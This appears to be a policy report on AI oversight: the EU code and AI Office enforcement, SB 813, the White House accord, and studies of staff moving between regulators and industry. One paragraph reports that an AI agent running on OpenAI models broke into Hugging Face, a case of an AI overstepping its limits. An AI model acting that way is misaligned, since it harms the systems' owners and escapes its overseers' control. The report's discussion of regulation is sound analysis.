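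No public body is known to have upheld or rejected the complaint, so it remains an allegation. The section on integrity in the Ombudsman's report for 2025 does not mention it. The three AI inquiries that she described as ongoing in May 2026 concerned technical standards, the use of AI by outside experts who assess funding bids, and the energy rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

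### Who signed, and what signing involves

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign.

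Meta's chief lobbyist had said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the code without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation before eventually signing. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies use refusal as a threat. They thought the Commission was underestimating the strength of its position, since it could give the code general validity without any company's agreement. In their view, a company that refused to sign would also have the harder task of proving that its alternative was just as good.

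The result supports part of their argument. Almost every leading developer signed the final text, which suggests that the code offered them something even though they had called its drafts excessive. But they may also have signed because the chairs had already conceded the points that mattered most to the companies. Meta's refusal suggests that the chairs did not give the companies everything they wanted, though it does not show how many would have refused to sign a stricter code.

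In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission gave providers more reason to sign the code. It said it would focus on checking whether signatories kept to the code, while other providers could expect more requests for information. It also promised to be lenient in the first year with signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment but were acting in good faith. This is close to how Ayres and Braithwaite think a regulator should start.

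Signatories also discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The third draft allowed the AI Office to encourage updates as the technology changed, but an update would bind only the signatories that signed it too. A developer can therefore accept the rules of 2025 and decline stricter ones later, although the Act would still apply to it. The taskforce also brings a few companies and the same officials together repeatedly, which, according to the theory, will help both honest cooperation and collusion. Publishing the taskforce's minutes could reduce the risk of collusion. During the drafting, the AI Office reportedly failed to distribute minutes even to participants.

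### The first months of supervision

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers form the kind of sanctions pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

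The Commission started with the mildest of its enforcement powers, formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

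The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. So the office had been negotiating privately with companies before it used its formal powers, and it used those powers on the companies that stayed away. This sequence fits Ayres and Braithwaite's model of regulation. A critic could reply that a company might avoid a formal request just by joining the talks. To decide between these readings, outsiders would need to know whether the companies that talked went on to publish their summaries.

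A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. That will be a better test of the office than its requests about outside evaluations were, because running an evaluation takes expertise, access and a willingness to contradict the developer.

The office has tried to reduce its dependence on the companies' own accounts. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and it has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and*. It also opened separate channels for whistleblowers, public complaints, and companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels let outsiders supply information, but they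 fall short of tripartism because a campaign group that files a complaint still cannot take part in the office's discussions with a provider.

An incident just before the powers took effect showed why the office needs such channels. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI had signed the code, which gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. Benifei's complaint does not establish whether OpenAI broke this commitment. The company may have thought the rule did not apply to an internal test, or it may have sent a confidential report that he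 had not seen. If the AI Office did first learn of the attack from a blog, the reporting system failed in the kind of case the chairs had designed it for.

Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Dialogue is compatible with firm enforcement as long as it has an end point. Enforcement is also politically difficult, because President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law. An AI Office that never fined an American developer might therefore be deferring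 to Washington rather than to the industry, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

### California's SB 813 and the White House accord

Two American arrangements leave more of the work to private organizations. One is California's SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The other is the White House accord on "super intelligence", which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026.

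| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks companies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Independent chairs, after consulting companies and others | The AI Office, with outside evaluators | The AI Office, through the AI Act |
| SB 813, as introduced | Private certifying organisations, in plans they submit to the state | The same organisations | The state Attorney General supervises the certifiers, and courts decide lawsuits |
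| White House accord | The White House and the signatory companies, by agreement | The companies' own controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | No public body has a legal power to do so under the accord |

In the version that McNerney introduced, a private body would apply to California's Attorney General for recognition as a "multistakeholder regulatory organization", with a plan for judging whether developers had reduced the risks of their models. If the Attorney General accepted the plan, the organisation could certify models for three years and then apply again. Certification would be voluntary for developers, and would give them a defence in court if someone sued them over an injury or property damage that a certified model had caused.

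A signatory to the EU code gets an easier way to show regulators that it complies, but no protection from lawsuits by people it has harmed. Nemitz and Oueslati predicted that American courts would treat a refusal to follow the EU code as a sign of negligence. SB 813, by contrast, would have explicitly protected companies from such lawsuits and let private organisations decide which companies qualified.

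Private certifiers could hire experts faster than a government agency and pay them better, which would help with the shortage of independent knowledge. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, each certifier has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals. Critics say credit rating agencies competed this way before the 2008 financial crisis. A certifier might resist to protect its reputation, but serious AI accidents may be too rare to expose a lax certifier in time. The Attorney General would then have to judge the quality of technical assessments, which would require some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

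The White House accord is closer to self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

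An outside auditor adds to a company's own promises if it can examine the models and publish what it finds. An auditor that reports only to the board will help directors more than the public. Under the EU code, an outside evaluator's findings go into a report that the AI Office receives and can challenge, but the accord gives no official an equivalent power.

Meta signed the accord after refusing the EU code, and xAI accepted it after signing only one of the code's three chapters. This is consistent with companies preferring commitments that nobody can enforce. Politics is another possible explanation. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that American companies were refusing the EU code partly to show support for their own government, and signing an accord with the president serves the same purpose. Companies that break their commitments could still face legal consequences under American consumer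 law, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that advertised an independent audit and never held one, if the commission's leaders were willing to discredit an agreement that the president had signed.

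## Statistical studies of staff who move between industry and regulators

Many of the experts an AI regulator could hire have worked for a developer or may want to. Economists have studied how such career moves affect other regulators by linking officials' decisions to their previous or later employers. AI agencies are too young for such studies, so the evidence comes from the regulation of patents, securities, banking and nursing homes.

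### Three hypotheses

Officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it. Economists call this the rent-seeking or quid-pro-quo hypothesis, although the official and the company need not make a deal, because an official can just avoid annoying a future employer.

The human-capital hypothesis predicts the opposite, that officials will be tough in order to show their skill. This hypothesis depends on why companies hire former officials. In a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, officials regulate better if employers want their technical knowledge, and worse if employers want their contacts. In a variant called "regulatory schooling", officials favour complex rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them.

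Recruits from industry may bring knowledge that helps them catch violations, or sympathy that makes them overlook violations.

| Hypothesis | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Officials go easy to win a job | Leniency toward the firms that later hire them, especially when those firms are recruiting |
| Officials are tough to show their skill | Tougher records among those who leave, especially for employers that need regulatory expertise |
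| Recruits from industry bring knowledge or sympathy | Tougher decisions than those of colleagues if knowledge matters more, softer ones if sympathy does |

### Officials who leave for industry

#### Patent examiners

The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office, where examiners often leave to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and traced which firms those examiners later joined. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or 8.5 to 11.9 extra grants for every 100 applications.

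A simple comparison could mislead, because some examiners are generous to everyone and some firms file better applications. The strictest version of the analysis therefore estimates an equation of this form:

Grant = examiner effect + firm effect + year effect + β × (1 if the firm later hired the examiner, otherwise 0) + error

For example, suppose an examiner approves 70% of applications from the firm she later joins and 60% of all others, while her colleagues approve 62% and 60%. Her approval rate is 10 points higher for the firm, but 2 of those points reflect its better applications, so β is about 8. She cannot have picked the easy applications, because the office assigns them almost at random within each specialised unit.

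Another explanation is that an examiner admired a firm's work, approved more of it for that reason, and then applied for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran three tests that make this less likely:

- Examiners who left were also more lenient toward other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about 5 points. They had probably considered working for some of those firms too.
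- The favouritism toward future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. An examiner's taste in firms should not follow the economy.
- Examiners who left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were also more likely to find a job. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern, so loyalty to a home region does not explain it.

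The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than others, and examiners had narrowed their claims less before approving them. But overall, departing examiners' patents received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, so the same people could be good at their job and still go easy on a future employer.

The total damage to the patent system was probably small, because examiners who later left to practise patent law handled only 7% of applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann did not claim that this was the patent office's most pressing problem.

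#### Securities lawyers

The best-known study on the other side is *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), which covers 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers measured the toughness of enforcement by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

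*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, a 2014 working paper by deHaan, Koh and colleagues, found that SEC lawyers who left for law firms differed little as a group from other SEC lawyers, though they won larger damages in cases that involved damages. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on this measure of specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% rise in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% rise in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. The human-capital hypothesis predicts this, since specialist firms have the most use for an SEC lawyer's expertise.

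The damages result is less secure than the other two. It lost statistical significance when the researchers ranked the hiring firms by prestige instead of by the number of SEC cases they had defended.

There were also some signs of favouritism. Among lawyers who left for specialist firms, those based in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, were less likely to have had criminal proceedings follow from their cases. Damages were also lower for clients of defence firms that employed more former SEC lawyers. The lower damages may come from influence that lawyers exercise after they leave the SEC, which a study of their own earlier cases would miss.

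#### Bank regulators and senior officials

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 careers from a professional networking website, covering 25 years and every American agency that supervises commercial banks. They compared the movement of staff with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. When enforcement was strict, more officials left for the private sector, and the number who joined the regulators rose even more. The rise in departures is the opposite of what would be expected if officials went easy on banks to win jobs.

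The researchers thought this fitted regulatory schooling rather than a quid pro quo, but they called their test "admittedly naïve". Regulators take severe action when banks are in trouble, and troubled banks have reason to hire people who know what the regulator wants, so departures could rise even if some officials had been lenient. The study measures movement across a whole state, so it cannot show how any official treated the bank that later hired them.

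In newer work, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that federal regulators who move between sectors issue more enforcement actions and oversee more rules, and more complex ones, than those who do not. They concluded that these officials build up "bureaucratic capital" for later use in the private sector. The finding counts against a general culture of leniency, but it does not show that the public is better protected. Complex rules can make former officials more valuable without making anyone safer, which is the drawback that regulatory schooling predicts.

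### What companies gain from hiring former regulators

If companies hire former regulators for their expertise, the companies should become better at managing the risks that regulators care about. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) tested this on executives at American financial firms between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, measures of its risk fell and its risk management activity rose. The effect was strongest for hires from agencies that directly monitor financial risk, and it did not appear at unregulated firms.

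*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that 31% of the 994 publicly traded firms in its sample had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management. According to the journal's summary of *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day a firm announced it was hiring a former regulator, and by 0.8% when the hire joined the board or became one of the top three executives.

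The rise in share price could reflect either expertise or influence. The fall in risk is better evidence for expertise, although a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might hire a former regulator as part of the change. Neither finding shows how the official behaved before leaving the regulator, since someone could go easy on a bank while regulating it and still make it safer after joining it.

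### Recruits from industry

The evidence on people who come from industry is thinner and mixed. The SEC researchers knew the lawyer's earlier employer in 195 of their 666 observations, each pairing one lawyer with one case. In 141 of these, the lawyer had come from a private law firm, and the results did not differ measurably from the rest. With so few observations, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

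*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examined the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes faced in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. But the inspectors who identified or sympathised with the industry were those who hoped for a job in it, whether or not they had worked in it before.

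Coming from industry and leaving for it affected the inspectors differently. A rule that slowed departures might have reduced their sympathy for industry, but it would not have changed the softer attitudes of former managers. Braithwaite had argued in *Responsive Regulation* that some sympathy helps cooperation, so in his view only part of what the survey measured was harmful. The survey recorded attitudes, and an inspector who dislikes punishment may still report every violation.

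The two studies may disagree because they covered different kinds of recruits. A defence lawyer has represented accused companies, while a nursing-home manager has run the kind of business under inspection and may find such businesses' excuses more convincing. A safety researcher who moves from a developer to an AI agency is more like the manager than the lawyer. Seniority may also matter.

Older research on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, found that commissioners from industry were more supportive of the industry. deHaan and colleagues noted a later objection that the effect of a commissioner's career is hard to separate from that of political party. A study of AI officials would have the same problem, because a government that wants light regulation may appoint people from industry for that reason.

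### Where the designs fail

#### Who chooses to move

People who leave an agency differ from those who stay. A talented lawyer may win larger damages and receive better job offers even if the prospect of a job never affected her work. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving, and their main results held. They also argued that if talent alone explained the results, the pattern would have appeared among all the lawyers who left, not just those who joined specialist firms. But specialist firms may be best at spotting talented SEC lawyers, so this argument does not rule out talent as the explanation.

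The patent study accounts for differences in talent better because it compares each examiner's decisions across firms. Talent might explain why an examiner is strict or generous overall, but it cannot explain why she is more generous to one firm than to others.

#### Outcomes that need not measure quality

More enforcement does not always mean better regulation. Damages may be high because a lawyer worked hard or because she pursued a large company over a minor fault. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) deals in part with how the researchers measured career incentives and regulatory oversight. Citations are also an imperfect measure of patent quality, but the patent study has some evidence on whether decisions were good as well as whether they were strict.

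The SEC study also covers only cases that the agency chose to bring. An official who wanted to please a law firm could drop an investigation into its client, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated without bringing a case. The researchers looked at scandals with heavy press coverage, where the agency had little choice but to act, and found no sign of leniency. That evidence is indirect, because a lawyer would have good reason to avoid leniency when reporters were watching.

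#### Promises that leave no record

A whistleblower can expose a bribe because it requires an agreement, but a job offer that both sides merely expect leaves no agreement to expose. Tabakovic and Wollmann stressed that tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern in their data as explicit deals. Their method can therefore detect favouritism without proving that anyone intended it.

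Shared attitudes are even harder to detect. An essay in ProMarket examined whether SEC enforcement lawyers also moved to and from firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. Of the enforcement lawyers it identified, none of those in the division in 2015 had left for traditional work of that kind, and only five of those there in 2019 had done it before. The essay suggested that cultural capture might explain this. If everyone in a division shares the outlook of corporate defence lawyers, comparing those who leave with those who stay will show no difference, however lenient the whole division is.

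### Why the findings conflict

Zheng's *The revolving door* described a growing body of research that found either no conclusive evidence of capture or tougher regulation by officials who move. The patent study is the main exception here, and the nature of the job probably explains much of the difference.

| | Patent examiners | SEC trial lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One examiner, with little real supervision | More than two lawyers per case on average, after the agency has decided to bring charges |
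| Who sees a tough decision | Mainly the law firm that filed the application | Courts, the press and other law firms |
| What leniency would give the future employer | Patents for its own clients | Usually nothing, because it was not defending the case |

An official's discretion matters because it limits the favours she can do for a firm. Patent supervisors approve most of their junior examiners' decisions without much checking, so an examiner can help a firm on her own, whereas an SEC lawyer would have to persuade colleagues or hide her reasons from them.

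Toughness is more likely to help a regulator's career when potential employers can see it. Court records name the SEC's lawyers, so a specialist law firm can see who won a difficult case against one of its rivals. The firm may also profit from strict enforcement, since companies that fear it hire more defence lawyers. A patent examiner who rejects a weak application gets no such recognition outside the office and annoys the firm that filed it.

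The two studies also tested different things. The SEC researchers found no lawyer who had joined a firm he had litigated against, so they could measure general toughness but hardly any favouritism toward a particular employer. Credit rating agencies offer a closer comparison with the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that analysts there gave higher ratings, by roughly 10% of a standard deviation, to companies that later hired them. The findings are therefore compatible, since officials may build a reputation for rigour in general and make exceptions for the few firms they hope to join.

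The favouritism found in the patent study roughly doubled when employers were hiring, so a study covering mostly years of weak hiring would find less favouritism than one covering years of strong hiring.

### Limits on later employment

Sheila Bair, a former head of one of the American bank regulators, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. None of the patent, SEC or banking studies compared officials who faced such a restriction with similar officials who did not, so they can only suggest what a ban would do.

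Milder limits do not stop people from leaving. For two years after leaving, former SEC staff had to disclose when they represented clients before the agency. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reported that the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had counted 789 such notices over five years, more than half of them from former enforcement staff. Former senior officials also could not appear before the SEC for a year, but they could still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO noted in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

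The agency would probably lose staff under a stricter limit on movement. Lucca and colleagues found that the median stay among bank regulators was six years, and that those with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of people who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), the same researchers' summary for the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, warned that tighter limits on movement could make it even harder to attract and keep talented people unless agencies also changed other incentives.

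A ban could also remove a reason to work hard. If the findings on the SEC are right, some of its lawyers pursued cases vigorously partly because good law firms would notice. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism but declined to recommend restrictions, because their data could not show whether the gain in fairness would outweigh the loss of talent and effort. Higher pay would weaken officials' motive to leave without these drawbacks, but governments would have to fund it.

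A narrower option is to bar officials from deciding cases that involve a company they are talking to about a job. This would have limited effect in the patent office, where examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them, but it would remove the most obvious conflicts without making recruitment much harder.

### How far the results carry to AI agencies

The biggest difference between patent examiners and AI regulators is that the examiners could choose among many law firms, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If AI regulators are lenient toward every likely employer, as patent examiners were, they could be lenient toward most of the companies they supervise. Banking offers some support for this concern. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 largest diversified American banks and found that the regulators with the most bureaucratic capital were more likely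 to join the top five. The most valuable officials may therefore end up at the companies that most need supervision.

An AI official's work may also be less visible than an SEC lawyer's. The public sees little of developers' safety reports under the EU code, so an official who finds a serious flaw in one may impress that developer, but rival developers and the public will rarely hear of it. In that respect the job resembles patent examination, where being tough did little to advance examiners' careers. Agencies could change this by publishing their evaluations and naming the staff who led them, though confidential or dangerous details would limit what they could release.

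A junior employee could not decide alone to restrict a leading model, because the decision would involve senior officials and attract intense attention. That makes favouritism harder, but the smaller choices that shape the decision, such as which tests to run or whether to accept a developer's explanation, may get much less scrutiny.

The type of employer may matter as much as the number of employers. SEC lawyers mostly joined law firms rather than the companies they had prosecuted, and specialist firms seem to have valued a record of tough cases. Independent evaluators and auditors could give AI regulators a similar reason to be strict if they wanted staff known for finding faults. But evaluators might also compete by being lenient, as certifiers under SB 813 might.

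Large pay gaps strengthen officials' incentive to do what future employers reward. By Tabakovic and Wollmann's 2024 figures, a patent examiner earned about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent agent in private practice could earn $100,000 or more and a new patent attorney up to $160,000. The gap between an AI agency and a leading developer is probably much wider. That would give officials a strong reason to do excellent work if they expect developers to reward technical skill, and an equally strong reason to be accommodating if they expect developers to reward goodwill.

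None of these studies covers officials who hold shares in the companies they regulate. A recruit who still owns part of an AI developer would gain immediately from a lenient decision, even without a job offer from the company or any sympathy for it. Shares are easier to deal with than attitudes, because an agency can require officials to sell them or stay out of decisions about that company. Selling may be difficult if the developer is not listed on a stock exchange, and requiring a sale may put off candidates who would have to give up a large sum.

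Researchers may never be able to repeat these studies on an AI agency, because it will make too few decisions. Under the usual statistical conventions, detecting a gap of 8.5 points from the patent office's approval rate of 63% would take roughly 500 decisions in each of the two groups compared. An agency that made 50 major decisions a year would need about 20 years to reach that total, even if the decisions split evenly between the groups. Any favouritism would have done its harm by then, so an outsider who wants to detect it sooner has to look at individual records of whom the agency hires, where its staff go, and which companies they meet.

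## Appointment and meeting records at online safety and AI agencies

Nobody has published a complete record of the people who move between technology companies and the agencies that oversee them. Such a record would list each recruit's previous employer, each leaver's next employer, and the companies each person dealt with while at the agency. Official biographies, press releases and news reports cover only a few people, mostly senior staff.

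| Person | From | To | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julie Inman Grant | Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe | eSafety Commissioner, Australia | Appointed November 2016, started January 2017 |
| Gill Whitehead | Google, then a forum of British regulators | Head of Ofcom's online safety group | 2023 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | The British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then a research nonprofit | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
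| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Niamh Sweeney | Facebook and WhatsApp, then the payments company Stripe | Data Protection Commissioner, Ireland | October 2025 |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for a few days | April 2026 |
| Sinéad McSweeney | Twitter, then the nonprofit Women for Election | Online Safety Commissioner, Ireland | November 2026 |

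The US centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Seven of the eight moves are from industry into government, probably because arrivals get more publicity. Ministers announce appointments, but a former official can often start a new job without any public notice. The list also leaves out junior staff, although in the patent office ordinary examiners favoured their future employers. It has no denominator either, so it can't show how common these moves are. Seven recruits from industry would be a lot for one agency with ten senior posts, but these seven went to six agencies over ten years.

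Appointment dates can be uncertain. The Law Society of Ireland's *Extra commissioner for Data Protection appointed* (2025) reported on 18 September that Sweeney's five-year term would begin on 13 October, while The Record's *Former Meta lobbyist's appointment to Irish data commission 'conflict of interest'* dates her appointment to 25 September.

The table does not include the EU AI Office. The office's first director, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official, and its lead scientific adviser came from a university. Their backgrounds are weak evidence about the technical staff below them, whose careers are not covered in press releases.

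### Contested appointments

#### Ireland's data protection and online safety commissioners

Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces European privacy law against many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Sweeney, who was appointed to the commission, worked for Meta from 2015 to 2021, lobbying first for Facebook in Ireland and then for WhatsApp across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Meta had been one of the commission's main opponents in court for much of the past 15 years, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*.

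Digital rights groups wrote to the government on 22 October 2025 to say that her past work raised questions about the commission's independence, according to The Irish Times' *Privacy groups assail appointment of ex-tech lobbyist to Irish tech regulator* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, then complained to the European Commission, arguing that EU law requires data protection authorities to be "above any suspicion of partiality".

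The council also objected that the panel that selected her had no technical experts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). A rival candidate had already complained that one panel member had worked as a lawyer for technology interests, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*.

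The Department of Justice replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, which it had made through the state's recruitment service. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that the European Commission said it had no power to act on such appointments, which left the argument about partiality undecided.

Sweeney accepted that some scrutiny was appropriate. In IAPP's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*, a report from a conference of privacy professionals, she said that on her first day she and the two other commissioners had discussed how her past might look.

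Her part in later decisions is hard to isolate because three commissioners lead the regulator together. This limits what she could do for a former employer, but a lenient decision on Meta would not show who had argued for it. It would be more informative to know whether she takes part in cases about Meta. As a former lobbyist, she knows how a company argues with officials, which may help the regulator resist those arguments, but she does not necessarily know how to inspect its systems.

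In November 2026 Ireland filled its other main online post in a similar way, appointing Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner. McSweeney spent a decade at Twitter, where she became global vice-president for public policy. She will oversee policy and research at the media regulator, and she and another commissioner will implement the online safety rules, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner* (2026).

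After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, she obtained a temporary court order to stop the company ending her employment, and the two sides later settled on confidential terms, according to The Journal's *Former Twitter exec who took company to court after Musk takeover*. Having sued the company, now called X, she is unlikely to defer to it, and it could even accuse her of bias against it. Outsiders cannot check whether the settlement still binds her.

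#### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Inman Grant has a longer record to judge. Her official biography, the eSafety Commissioner's *Our Commissioner*, describes two decades in public policy and safety roles in the technology industry, including 17 years at Microsoft. The Family Online Safety Institute's profile, *Julie Inman Grant*, adds that she set up Microsoft's corporate affairs work in Australia and New Zealand.

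She has since acted against her former employers. In October 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for failing to properly answer its questions about child sexual abuse material, and X challenged the agency in court and lost. She later told a Senate committee in her opening statement, *eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant*, that eight of the largest technology companies were "continually failing" to stop predators from using their services. Musk and the US congressman Jim Jordan have attacked her personally, according to Biometric Update's *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*.

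This is evidence against the idea that recruits from industry always protect it. It is weaker evidence against cultural capture, because an official can punish particular companies and still accept the industry's view of what is feasible, as she did when defending the codes. X had also changed owner and lost most of its staff by the time eSafety fined it, so she was not punishing former colleagues. InnovationAus reported her reappointment, and she is due to leave office by 2027. Her next job will provide further evidence.

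#### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI, then replaced him while he was still joining. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

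Burns made no decisions that anyone could assess. His replacement, Chris Fall, had no obvious tie to an AI developer. He came from MITRE, a research nonprofit, and had run the Energy Department's science office. Fall resigned in July, and the director of the centre's parent agency became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

During Fall's three months as director, reports emerged that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about the reports in a letter on 26 June (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Having a director from outside the industry therefore did not make the centre independent of the White House, which has its own reasons to keep bad news about American companies quiet.

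### Rules on waiting periods, withdrawal and shares

Most waiting periods apply to people who leave government, whereas the objections in Ireland and the United States concerned people who were joining it.

American law deals with shares and job offers most directly. A federal official commits a crime by taking part in a specific matter that affects his own finances or those of a company he is negotiating a job with. Small holdings in listed companies are exempt. An official who owns a significant stake in an AI developer must therefore sell it or stay out of decisions about that company, unless he gets a waiver. Officials should also normally avoid specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality.

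That last rule could have kept Burns out of testing Anthropic's models. A bank regulator supervises thousands of institutions, so colleagues can easily take over one company's cases. But an AI agency oversees so few developers that a director who withdraws from one company's cases could miss a large part of the agency's work.

Former American officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. They can still advise a new employer in private, the same gap that watchdogs criticised at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

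EU officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and their former institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials generally may not lobby their former colleagues for a year after they leave. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute are civil servants, so they need permission for some outside jobs after leaving. This requirement lasts up to two years for the most senior grades.

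Sweeney listed the Irish laws that apply to her, including the Ethics in Public Office Act and the Regulation of Lobbying Act. The ethics law mainly requires officials to declare interests that could influence them, and the lobbying law restricts senior officials from lobbying their former body for a year after they leave. Neither requires a former lobbyist to wait before joining the regulator she used to lobby.

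### Routine contact and compulsory notices

Ofcom teams supervise the largest and riskiest online services. They meet company staff regularly, ask how the company assesses its risks, and press for changes without opening a formal investigation. The companies know that Ofcom can demand information if they are evasive. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond to its information requests.

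Regular supervision can reveal problems early, for the same reason that coal-mine safety directors confided in inspectors. But it leaves the public with little to examine. Outsiders will not know whether a company dropped a risky feature after a call from its supervisor, or whether the supervisor accepted a weak excuse.

Australia's eSafety relies more on compulsory notices, which require a company to answer written questions. It then publishes a summary of the answers so that campaigners and journalists can compare companies, but lawyers usually draft the replies. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports a statement Inman Grant made to mark ten years in her post. She argued that company policies and assurances do not show whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the skills and powers to examine the systems themselves.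 Her doubts carry some weight because she has had the power to issue compulsory notices and has also had a career inside these companies.

#### What meeting registers record

Registers of meetings show some of this contact. The European Commission requires its commissioners to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and since 2025 it has required the same of all its managers, including those in the AI Office. In Ireland, lobbyists themselves must file returns three times a year. British departments publish the meetings of ministers and their most senior officials, which leaves out most of the AI Security Institute's staff.

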